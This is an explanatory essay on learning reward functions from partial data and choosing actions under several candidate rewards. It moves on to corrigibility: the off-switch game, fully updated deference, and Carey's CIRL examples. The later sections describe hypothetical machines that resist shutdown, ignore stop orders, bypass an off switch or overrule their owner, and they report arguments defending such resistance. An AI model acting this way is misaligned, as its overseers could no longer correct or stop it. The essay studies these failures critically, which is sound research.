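$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the data, $x$ is the learner's output, such as a policy, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from that output if $r$ were the true reward function. $\mathcal{I}$ is the *uninformativeness* of the data for the intended use. The learner can stop if $\mathcal{I}$ is below the threshold. Otherwise, someone has to collect other data or accept a weaker guarantee.

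In their example, Alice, a simulated person, puts a value on each of three objects along a road. The learner has six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, and must estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving down the road to another. The true answer is 0.39. The values that fit the feedback imply answers between −0.62 and 1.02, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods would pick any reward function that fits, and their answer could be off by as much as 1.64. The range also includes zero, so the learner can't tell from the feedback which way of driving Alice prefers.

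With limited data, the learner also has to estimate the set $\mathcal{R}$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, for problems like Alice's, the loss is at most $\mathcal{I} + \epsilon$ with high probability. More samples of the same kind reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\mathcal{I}$. The regret rule combines the two into one number, but a developer who knows them separately can tell whether to collect more data or different data.

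This rule is as strict about far-fetched reward functions as Skalse and colleagues' test for harmless ambiguity. It uses no prior, but it still depends on assumptions. For example, Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1, and wider limits would have widened Alice's range.

### Guarantees in the limit and in finite time

Many results about learning guarantee only good behavior in the long run. A learner could satisfy such a guarantee even if it gave terrible advice for a thousand years, as long as its advice was good after that. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, an essay on an online forum, expresses doubt that anyone can prove much more.

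The essay imagines that someone has built a machine that correctly interprets evidence about what people would want on reflection. Such a machine can learn almost any utility function, so some series of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny chance of flipping exactly the bits needed to produce that series. Nobody can therefore prove that the machine will be safe for its whole life with probability 1. But such errors are so rare that a competent learner should be able to cope with them in the long run.

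The essay's author accepts the risk of cosmic rays and asks what guarantee designers should aim for instead. One commenter replied that designers could drop the demand for certainty and use a finite-time bound, under which, by time $T$, the machine loses no more than $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The commenter expected such bounds to be provable for environments with clearly defined states and known kinds of transitions, but probably not in general. Bajgar and colleagues' theorem is a bound of this type for small environments.

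Another reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which a machine lets a human adviser act whenever it isn't confident that an action is safe. This method also has a regret bound, which assumes that the adviser never makes an irreparable mistake and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. It also assumes that the machine receives reliable rewards, so it doesn't have to infer what someone wants from their behaviour.

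This debate is about how soon a learner learns all it can from its data. A learner that sees only Ines's old log reaches odds of 0.71 to 0.29 in the limit, and a finite-time bound could at most establish how quickly it approaches those odds. To learn more, it needs data that distinguish the remaining candidates.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a condition under which a finite number of demonstrators can supply such data. The condition concerns the candidate reward functions under which the ideal expert's behaviour would fall short of the best by at least a given margin. If each of these conflicts with the behaviour of at least one possible demonstrator, then some finite group of demonstrators conflicts with them all. The proof doesn't show how large the group must be or how to find its members.

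The learner can also watch one expert in several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a finite-time guarantee for a learner that chooses which environment to use next. The learner tries each available environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices, then picks the environment that would add the most information. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

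After $n$ rounds, the learner's regret in the worst of the available environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$, however many environments there are. Reducing the regret tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many rounds, whereas under the older bounds that Trinh and colleagues examined, it takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the learner to know how noisy the expert's choices are. If the learner is wrong about the noise, the regret has an extra term that grows with the expert's suboptimality.

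In environments outside the available set, the regret shrinks at the same rate but only down to a fixed remainder, which comes from parts of the reward function that can't be learned in any of the available environments. If a robotics lab can vary the weight and friction of objects but not their fragility, no number of demonstrations there will show how much the owner minds a broken glass.

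## Choosing an action while several reward functions remain possible

A learner can collect data forever and still have several possible reward functions left, but it has to act in the meantime. Suppose a machine looks after Ines's house while she is abroad and can't be reached. She never goes into her late father's workshop in the garden. She may consider it wasted space, or she may want to keep it as he left it but find it too painful to enter. Both explanations predict that she stays out, so observing this doesn't change their relative odds from the prior.

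The machine can turn the workshop into a studio, restore it to the way her father had it, clean and sort the shelves, or wait.

| Action | $R_1$: wants the space | $R_2$: wants to keep the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| A: turn it into a studio | 10 | −20 |
| B: restore it | −2 | 12 |
| C: clean and sort | 4 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

### Following the likeliest candidate, or averaging

The simplest rule is to act as if the most probable reward function were true. Trinh and colleagues' robot planned this way. Under this rule, the machine builds the studio whether $R_1$ has a probability of 90 percent or 51 percent, because the rule ignores how much Ines would lose if $R_2$ were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call both this method and methods that pick any reward function that fits "best-case" methods.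 Such methods work well if the guess is right, but in experiments they have often failed in new settings.

The expected-reward rule weights each score by its probability. If $p$ is the probability of $R_1$, the actions are worth

$$A:\ 30p - 20 \qquad B:\ 12 - 14p \qquad C:\ 3 + p$$

At 90/10, A is worth 7 and C is worth 3.9, so the machine builds the studio. At 70/30, A is worth 1 and C is worth 3.7, so it cleans the shelves. The machine switches from A to C when $p$ falls below $23/29$, or about 79 percent, and from C to B when $p$ falls below 60 percent.

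At 90/10, this rule takes 2 points off the value of A for the possible loss of 20, but it adds no further caution. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) points out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function. A machine that is unsure between $R_1$ and $R_2$ therefore acts exactly like one that is certain of their average.

### Planning for the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* proposes a more cautious approach. It considers a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, but who forgets that lava exists. Any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's maps, so the robot should be very unsure what the right score is. In simulations, a robot that took the designer's reward function literally often walked into the lava, while one that drew many reward functions from its posterior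 and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. The cautious robot avoided lava less reliably when a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains had already labelled each square. Another drawback is that the robot would also avoid good things the designer forgot to mention, "like a giant pot of gold".

In the workshop, the lowest scores are −20 for A, −2 for B, 3 for C and 0 for waiting, so a machine that maximizes the lowest score picks C. But this result depends on where each reward function has its zero. Adding 30 to every score under $R_2$ doesn't change what Ines would choose if $R_2$ were true, but it changes the lowest scores to 10, −2, 4 and 0, so the machine builds the studio (A). Subtracting 30 instead would make it restore the workshop.

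Someone therefore has to choose a reference point. *Inverse Reward Design* tested giving the robot's starting state the same value under every candidate reward function, and also tested using the average of what the robot would have encountered on the designer's maps. The average worked best in those tests, but according to the paper, the right choice probably depends on the situation.

Minimising the largest regret solves the problem of the zero. It compares each action with the best one available under the same reward function, so any constant cancels:

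$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \big(V_i^* - V_i^{\pi}\big)$$

$V_i^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under candidate $R_i$, and $V_i^*$ is the highest value that any policy reaches under it.

| Action | Regret if $R_1$ is true | Regret if $R_2$ is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The machine picks C regardless of how likely each candidate is, because this criterion, like the worst-case stopping rule in the previous section, needs no prior. If either candidate is true, cleaning the shelves gives Ines at most 9 points less than the best action would. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion but did not endorse it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes it as a game against an adversary who chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. *Optimizing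 Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies it to sets of decision problems that can differ in their transition probabilities and starting states as well as their rewards.

Under minimax regret, removing an option the machine would not have taken can change its choice, which never happens under the expected-reward rule. Suppose the builders are unavailable, so that A is impossible. The best score under $R_1$ falls from 10 to 4, and the largest regrets become 6 for B, 9 for C and 12 for waiting. The machine now restores the workshop instead of cleaning it, even though it would not have built the studio.

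With infinitely many candidates, minimax regret also needs a limit on how large rewards can be. Lazzati and Metelli note that without one, the worst-case regret of every policy can be infinite. The usual limit keeps every reward between −1 and 1, but nobody knows how this choice biases the result.

### Choosing the middle of the set

Another idea is to plan with a reward function from the middle of the set. Lazzati and Metelli propose the *centroid*, which is the average of all the reward functions that fit, within some limits. Suppose $w_i$ is the weight of candidate $R_i$, the weights add up to one, and $\bar R = \sum_i w_i R_i$ is the centroid. Then

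$$\sum_i w_i\big(V_i^* - V_i^{\pi}\big) = \sum_i w_i V_i^* \;-\; V_{\bar R}^{\pi}$$

The left side is the average regret. The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so the policy that does best under the centroid also has the smallest average regret. Choosing that policy is the expected-reward rule with weights in place of probabilities. If the two candidate reward functions for the workshop have equal weights, the centroid gives −5 to A, 5 to B and 3.5 to C, so the machine restores the workshop.

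The hard part is choosing weights when there is no information beyond the demonstrations. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others before any data arrive, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those reward functions. They instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions, in a way that gives every deterministic policy an equal share. For a Boltzmann-rational person who visits every state, the centroid is then, up to scale,

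$$\bar R(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The centroid gives the person's most frequent action in each state a score of 0 and gives rarer actions negative scores. This is almost the same as the "do whatever the person does" reward function that economists can construct for any behaviour. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that pressing left moved the agent right. A machine planning with the centroid still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited.

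The centroid gives an optimal policy in the environment where the learner watched the person, if the model of error is right, but it can give a worse one elsewhere. On Ines's longer trip, she takes the river route on 69 percent of evenings, so the centroid gives −0.8 to driving straight home and 0 to everything else. If the river road is then closed half the time, a machine using the centroid still sends her to the river, even though under her true rewards setting out for the river is worth 0.9 and driving straight home is worth 1. Lazzati and Metelli's weights are also neutral only in the original environment and may again favour some policies in a new one.

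One could instead use the *Chebyshev centre*, the reward function whose greatest distance from any candidate is as small as possible. Lazzati and Metelli show that it does not always fit the data. With two candidates it is the midpoint, so the machine again restores the workshop. The two kinds of centre differ when there are many similar candidates. If someone splits $R_1$ into nine nearly identical versions and gives all ten candidates equal weight, the Chebyshev centre hardly moves, but the centroid moves to the 90/10 average and a machine using the centroid builds the studio.

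### The problem of scale

All these calculations assume that a point under $R_1$ is worth as much as a point under $R_2$. But Skalse and colleagues proved that many kinds of data do not determine the scale of a reward function. Such data could show that, if Ines wants to keep the workshop, losing it would harm her more than restoring it would benefit her, but not whether the loss is −20 or −60 under $R_1$.

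Suppose someone triples every score under $R_2$. At 90/10, the expected rewards become

$$A:\ 9 - 6 = 3 \qquad B:\ -1.8 + 3.6 = 1.8 \qquad C:\ 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5$$

The machine now cleans the shelves instead of building a studio, although Ines's behaviour and the odds have not changed. A is the best choice for factors below about 2.3, C for factors between 2.3 and 6, and B for factors above 6. Minimax regret has the same problem. With $R_2$ tripled, the largest regret is 27 for C and 12 for B, so the machine restores the workshop.

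If $c$ is the factor applied to $R_2$, the expected-reward rule maximises

$$p_1 V_1^{\pi} + p_2\, c\, V_2^{\pi}$$

If $R_2$ has probability $p_2$ and is multiplied by $c$, its weight in the expected reward depends only on the product $p_2c$. Tripling $R_2$ when the probabilities are 90/10 therefore leads to the same choice of action as leaving it alone and changing the probabilities to 75/25. Developers could carefully justify a prior and then undo that work by rescaling the rewards.

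Noisy choices determine the scale of a reward function only if the learner knows the person's reliability $\beta$. Here the learner would have to know that Ines is equally reliable under both explanations, which is another assumption about how she errs.

A better solution is to compare the candidates in a unit they share, if they have one. In the drive-home example, every candidate took off one point per minute, so liking the river was worth 15 minutes of driving. Using minutes as the unit is reasonable if the candidates disagree only about the river and the motorway. It still assumes that a minute matters equally to Ines whichever candidate is true, much as economists assume a known reward for their anchor action. Candidates that disagree about almost everything have no such unit.

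Philosophers face this difficulty when they ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that eating meat is a harmless pleasure and 10 percent confident that it is a serious wrong. To find the best choice on average, they need to know how many meals' worth of pleasure the wrong would outweigh. The first theory contains no such wrong, and the second may not measure wrongs in units of pleasure, so neither provides that number.

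One proposed solution is to scale the reward functions so that each has the same range between its best and worst options. In the workshop, the scores range over 12 points under $R_1$ and 32 under $R_2$, so this would shrink $R_2$ to three eighths of its size. At 70/30, the machine would then build the studio instead of cleaning the shelves. But equal ranges rule out the possibility that more is at stake under one reward function than under the other. If Ines wants to keep the workshop, losing it might matter far more to her than gaining a studio would if she wanted the space.

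There may also be no correct exchange rate. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people find some options incomparable. Someone forced to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other next week. A learner that assumes one option must be better or the two must be tied would classify this as irrational. If the person chose each option half the time, a Boltzmann learner would infer that they are equally good. But if they were, a small improvement to one should make the person prefer it, and with incomparable options it often doesn't.

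### Acting only where the candidates agree

A machine can avoid both the odds and the scale by acting only when an action beats waiting under every candidate:

$$V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\text{wait}} \quad \text{for every } i$$

In the workshop, only C passes. Multiplying $R_2$ by any positive number doesn't change this, because it can't turn a gain into a loss.

The rule can give up a lot of expected value. If the machine could not clean the shelves, it would wait even at 90/10, when the studio has an expected value of 7. The rule also doesn't determine which action to take when several pass and each is best under a different candidate. A single far-fetched candidate can also block every action. If the set contains both a reward function and its negation, no action can pass, because any action that is better than waiting under one is worse under the other. The rule is useful only if someone first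 makes a normative assumption that excludes such candidates.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole if its builders don't trust their own moral views. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In an important sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish to be, then act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

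Yudkowsky asks for more agreement before the AI steers people towards a specific future than before it prevents something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

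This standard is looser than unanimity, which would be hopeless with billions of people because somebody would object to almost anything. Yudkowsky also counts how strongly people hold their wishes, so a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60 percent. This brings back the problem of scale, because the AI has to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and their choices alone do not provide a common unit.

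All versions of the rule treat waiting as safe, but it often isn't. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay that warns against fixing today's moral opinions in place, says that leaving the future open does not mean doing nothing while the world is destroyed. An article from Harvard Law School on AI in medicine similarly argues that a concern about a new proposal should also apply to the status quo. It adds that some people see a moral difference between causing a harm and leaving one in place. Building that difference into a machine is also a normative assumption.

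The formula can account for the harm done by waiting if someone estimates it. Suppose the workshop roof leaks, so waiting is worth −3 under both candidate reward functions. Restoring the workshop, worth −2 under one and 12 under the other, now also beats waiting under both. The machine may do either B or C, and it needs another rule to choose between them.

Often no option is neutral. Ines has to drive home by some road, so a navigation app that waits leaves her on the one she already takes. If she likes the river, the river road beats the new town road by 10 points. If she dislikes motorways, the town road beats the river road by 5. Neither road is better under both candidates, so the rule keeps her on whichever road she took first, even if she took it only because of roadworks. Yudkowsky saw a similar danger in the 2004 proposal. If changing the rules requires broad agreement, the programmers'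 first version may be too hard to improve on. He also acknowledged that leaving decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

### What provisional values consist of

The rules lead to different actions even when the machine has the same data and the same two candidate reward functions. The rule in the last row gives both candidates equal weight, however probable each one is.

| Rule | 90/10 | 70/30 | 90/10, with $R_2$ tripled |
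|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest candidate | A | A | A |
| Maximise expected reward | A | C | C |
| Minimise the largest regret | C | C | B |
| Act only on agreement | C | C | C |
| Use the midpoint of the candidates | B | B | B |

A weighted set of reward functions therefore describes only part of the provisional values a system acts on. In practice, those values consist of a prior, a scale for each candidate reward function and a decision rule. Some rules ignore the prior or the scale, but then the choice of rule has more influence on what the system does. The agreement rule also needs a definition of waiting. More data of the same kind would not settle any of these choices, so the system's builders make them, perhaps without noticing.

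Developers can at least show how much the machine's choice depends on the prior and the scales. Under the expected-reward rule, each candidate's combined weight is its probability times its scale. The machine builds the studio if $R_1$'s combined weight is more than about 3.8 times $R_2$'s, cleans the shelves if it is between 1.5 and 3.8 times, and restores the workshop if it is lower. A developer who reports these limits needs to defend only the claim that this ratio falls within a certain range, not an exact prior or scale.

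## Whether an unfinished learner still accepts correction

The machine looking after Ines's house had to choose on its own because it couldn't reach her. Suppose it can now ask her before it builds the studio. It still assigns 90 percent probability to the candidate who wants the space and 10 percent to the one who wants to keep the workshop. *Deference* means letting a human approve, correct or stop an action instead of acting on one's own estimate. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts such correction even when its designers have made mistakes.

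It is reasonable to hope that a learner uncertain about what people want will listen to them if they can resolve its uncertainty. But the data that leave a reward function partially identifiable may include everything a person could say to the machine, so listening might not resolve the uncertainty that remains. Permanent uncertainty may therefore not be enough to make a machine corrigible, and partial identifiability may not make it safer.

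### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this hope. A robot is considering an action worth some amount $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

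*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Russell. A robot assistant could book an expensive hotel for its owner. As far as the robot knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so a robot that couldn't ask would book. If it asks, and she knows what she wants, she has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. The extra 8 points come from her refusals, which avoid an average loss of 20 in the other 40 percent of cases.

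Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows exactly those actions that are good for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting at once. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident about which. For example, if a booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5.

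Now suppose that the owner answers by tossing a coin. The robot is exactly as uncertain as it was in the first example, but asking is worth only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so it books without asking. In general, when acting looks better than doing nothing, the gain from asking is

$$V_{\text{ask}} - V_{\text{act}} = -P(\text{no})\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no}]$$

Asking is worthwhile only if the robot, after hearing "no", would itself expect the action to do harm. When the owner knows what she wants, a refusal lowers the booking's expected value to −20. When she tosses a coin, it stays at 10. **Deference depends on what the human can still tell the machine, and uncertainty alone does not produce it.**

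A second theorem separates the two influences. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by the human's responsiveness to $U$, so it is zero if her choice does not depend on $U$, however uncertain the robot is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

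Designers could try to make a robot more willing to wait by programming it to be more uncertain than its evidence justifies. In simulations, this increased the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Deference that runs out

Suppose Ines's answers match what she wants 95 percent of the time. When the odds that she wants the space are 9 to 1, building the studio at once is worth 7 and asking first is worth 8.45, so the machine asks. She approves, which raises the odds to 171 to 1. When the builders arrive, Ines tells the machine to stop. The odds fall back to 9 to 1, building the studio is again worth 7, and the machine tells the builders to carry on.

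If Ines had refused at the start, the machine would have obeyed, because the studio's expected value would have fallen to about −10. Her earlier approval made it less responsive to her later refusal. The machine treats the two answers as noisy readings of one fixed reward function, so it attributes her change of mind to error. A second request to stop would still work here, but after several approvals she would have to ask many times.

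Yudkowsky's argument is the best-known objection to relying on uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates it with an AI that considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, equally probable. No outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that people know which function is correct and would pursue it fairly well on their own.

The AI begins to favour $U_1$ and to act on it, and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ are now equally probable. It could continue with $U_1$, switch to $U_2$ or $U_3$, pursue a compromise between those two, or shut down and leave the matter to people. It prefers shutdown to the compromise if

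$$\tfrac12 U_2(u_\Delta) + \tfrac12 U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

where $u_\Delta$ is the compromise and $v_i$ is what people would achieve if $U_i$ were correct. Suppose the AI could score 100 by pursuing the correct function, the compromise scores 50 under both, and people would score 60 on their own. The AI then shuts down, although it is far more capable than the people it defers to.

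But the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, find out from people which function is correct, and then pursue that one itself. If this scores 95, it beats shutdown. The AI can foresee this from the beginning, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Yudkowsky calls the AI "fully updated" once it has all the evidence it can get. Long before that point, a sufficiently capable AI would accept or resist correction as if it already had the utility function it expects to end up with.

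Making the AI believe that it can't find out which function is correct doesn't save the scheme, as Arbital explains. The AI defers only if it believes that what people do depends on which function is correct, and in that case it can learn the answer by watching them. If it sees no such connection, it has no reason to defer and follows the expected-reward rule from the previous section.

A forum post called *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* reaches the same conclusion. It suggests that anyone who hopes uncertainty will make an agent cautious should think instead about how much the agent expects to learn. The post adds that this amount falls to zero quite fast as the agent follows its own policy.

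A permanently uncertain learner therefore has no lasting reason to accept correction. It stops deferring about differences between possible reward functions once people have settled them, and it never had a reason to defer about differences that people can't settle.

### Whether a better prior would help

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that the example works only because the AI's prior gives zero probability to everything people really want. He argued that if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that differed from it by 0.1 percent, people would probably still do much better than they would on their own. Russell also questioned the sixth option. If continuing to observe people is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to object to it. Otherwise, the AI has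 a reason to ask permission for that too.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write down, the AI's average guess about human values would still be far off at that point. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thought the disagreement came down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could no longer be corrected.

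Ivan Vendrov defended the uncertainty approach with an argument similar to Russell's. He assumed that the prior gives the true utility function some probability, and considered an AI that resists shutdown because it believes shutdown would make things worse. He argued that resisting does people no harm by their own standards if the AI is right, and that more capable machines should be wrong less often. In the discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one participant described a machine that correctly judges shutdown harmful and resists it as "aligned but not corrigible".

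Christiano replied that this assumes away the reason people want corrigibility. Many researchers expect the prior to be wrong or human values to be unidentifiable from the available data. They hoped that corrigibility would protect them from the consequences, and the argument about full updating shows that uncertainty doesn't provide that protection. Christiano also thinks a machine could plausibly learn corrigibility itself as a narrow goal, in which case the problem might never become serious.

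Partial identifiability strengthens Christiano's point, because a prior that includes the truth isn't enough. In the earlier example of Ines's lunch, the machine gives her true reward function a probability of 40 percent, but it gives the negation 60 percent and so plans to serve her the spoiled salad.

If the machine asked, Ines would refuse. Both explanations predict this, since under the true one she hates spoiled salad and under the other she always chooses the opposite of what she wants. Her refusal would change neither the odds nor the plan, so the machine has no reason to ask. If she shouts or reaches for the off switch, both explanations predict that too. She can't correct the machine, even though its prior included the truth and it remains almost as uncertain as it could be between two candidates. A more capable machine would do no better, because no further evidence would distinguish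 the two explanations.

This case is artificial, because a single assumption about people's competence would rule out the negated explanation. The workshop is a more realistic case. Suppose the machine believes Ines finds the subject so painful that she would refuse any proposal about it, whichever candidate is true. The studio would still be worth 7 after she refused, so the machine builds it.

Some defenders of Bayesian learning argue that if people objected persistently enough, a good learner would infer that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and add new ones. This could work when the objections are improbable under every hypothesis on the list, but not in the spoiled salad or workshop examples, where the machine predicted the objections.

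Permanent uncertainty did no harm when Ines had only two roads home. It is dangerous when two candidate reward functions call for different actions but predict the same responses from people. Developers could search for such pairs before they rely on the machine to ask questions.

### When the machine distrusts the answer

Even an informative answer may not be informative enough. Neth considers a robot that believes its owner's answer has a probability $\epsilon$ of being the opposite of what she wants. It may have misheard her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good for her, and $L$ the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth $G - L$ and asking is worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon L$, so when $G$ is larger than $L$, the robot asks only if

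$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{G + L}$$

In the first hotel example, $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, so the robot asks unless it expects an error rate above 31 percent. In the second, $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5, so it books without asking if it expects an error rate above about 1.2 percent. For any error rate above zero, the robot stops asking once it is confident enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken deference to gathering free information, but Neth shows that the two can differ. In the second example, with an error rate of 2 percent, the robot loses nothing by listening to its owner's answer if it can then do as it likes. If she refused, it would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 points, so it would book anyway. Deferring would oblige it to obey her, so it avoids deferring.

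This behaviour may be sensible if the robot's prior is reasonable, as with the car carrying the toddler. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying correctly what people want. Neth points out that whether the robot defers now depends on its prior, and that the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify. Where the data can't settle what people want, the robot also keeps relying on that prior however much it learns.

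Neth's other objection is that a robot might not value information at all. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and an agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of precise ones may do the same. Yet designers might choose either approach to make a machine more cautious. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. In some choices, that possibility gives it a reason to refuse free information.

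Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow such decision rules, but notes that nothing in current designs obviously corresponds to them. He doesn't estimate how often a machine would fail to defer, but argues that one failure could be enough if the action is irreversible. In another example from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it goes ahead without asking.

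Guarantees that a machine will defer tend to depend on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent complies with shutdown under four conditions. One is that the human never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed, and another is that the agent knows everything the human has observed. The first would not hold if Ines panicked and pressed the button unnecessarily, and the second would not hold if a neighbour had told her something her machine didn't know.

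### Machines with a mistake in their own code

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers machines whose model of the human's reward function is wrong. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one example, a number $\theta$, which only the human knows, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe one is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

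A faulty machine always takes the risky action, because it predicts a payoff of either 2 or 54. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can gain at most 2 in any game, so no strategy gives them a positive expected payoff.

Adding an off switch does not help. Suppose the human can order a shutdown after the machine has taken the risky action but before the damage occurs. The faulty formula ranks carrying on above shutting down for either value of $\theta$, so the machine treats the order as one of the human's rare mistakes and ignores it. The earlier theorems don't apply, because they require the machine to have the correct posterior.

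A switch that physically overrides the machine's decision makes the game worth 0.9 to the human. But if the machine can take another route that avoids the switch, a faulty one will take it. Carey tests two ways of removing this incentive with a compensating reward:

- If the machine earns a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing.
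- If shutting down earns exactly what the machine expects from carrying on, the result depends on trifles. The machine stays within reach of the switch if avoiding it costs slightly more, and avoids the switch if it could, say, put the switch's parts to some other small use.

Carey also examines a safeguard in which the machine obeys for a trial period and then checks whether its model predicted the human's choices. This fails if the machine can't tell two actions apart. It might see the human repeatedly choose the better of the two, record perfect predictions, and then carry out the worse one forever.

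The games use invented numbers, so they show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Carey concludes that, in practice, shutdown should not rely on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious errors. Carey would prefer it to rely on a small, simple module whose code people can verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't describe how to build such a module.

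*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports the case for a separate mechanism by proving a no-go theorem about agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The theorem covers agents that earn nothing after shutdown, can change their own reward, and have a programmed reward that is positive in some states people consider catastrophic.

### Incomplete preferences

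Benavoli and colleagues look for a reason to defer in the structure of what people want. They first rebuild the off-switch game with a machine that learns from a person's comparisons, and prove the following results:

| | Machine is certain what she wants | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices always match her wants | Deferring is as good as acting | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | The machine never defers | It depends on how uncertain the machine is and how often she errs |

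In one experiment, 1,000 simulated people each gave a machine 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its best estimate of what the person wanted never deferred to them, while machines that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

Most methods of collecting comparisons make people choose between options they find incomparable, which can make them look irrational, as the previous section described. Suppose Ines cares about having space and preserving her father's memory. The studio scores 10 on the first and −20 on the second, and waiting scores 0 on both. If she has to choose, she weighs the two, and the weights vary from day to day. Say the weights average 0.7 for space and 0.3 for her father's memory, so the studio is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ on average, but she still refuses it on 40 percent of days.

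A machine that assumes a single reward function and is certain that the studio is worth 1 will build it without asking her, because asking is worth only $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. Her conflict between two values thus gives the machine a reason to overrule her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if she can say that the options are incomparable and the machine learns both scores. Deferring to her is then never worse than acting on both scores at once, as long as her choices match her wants.

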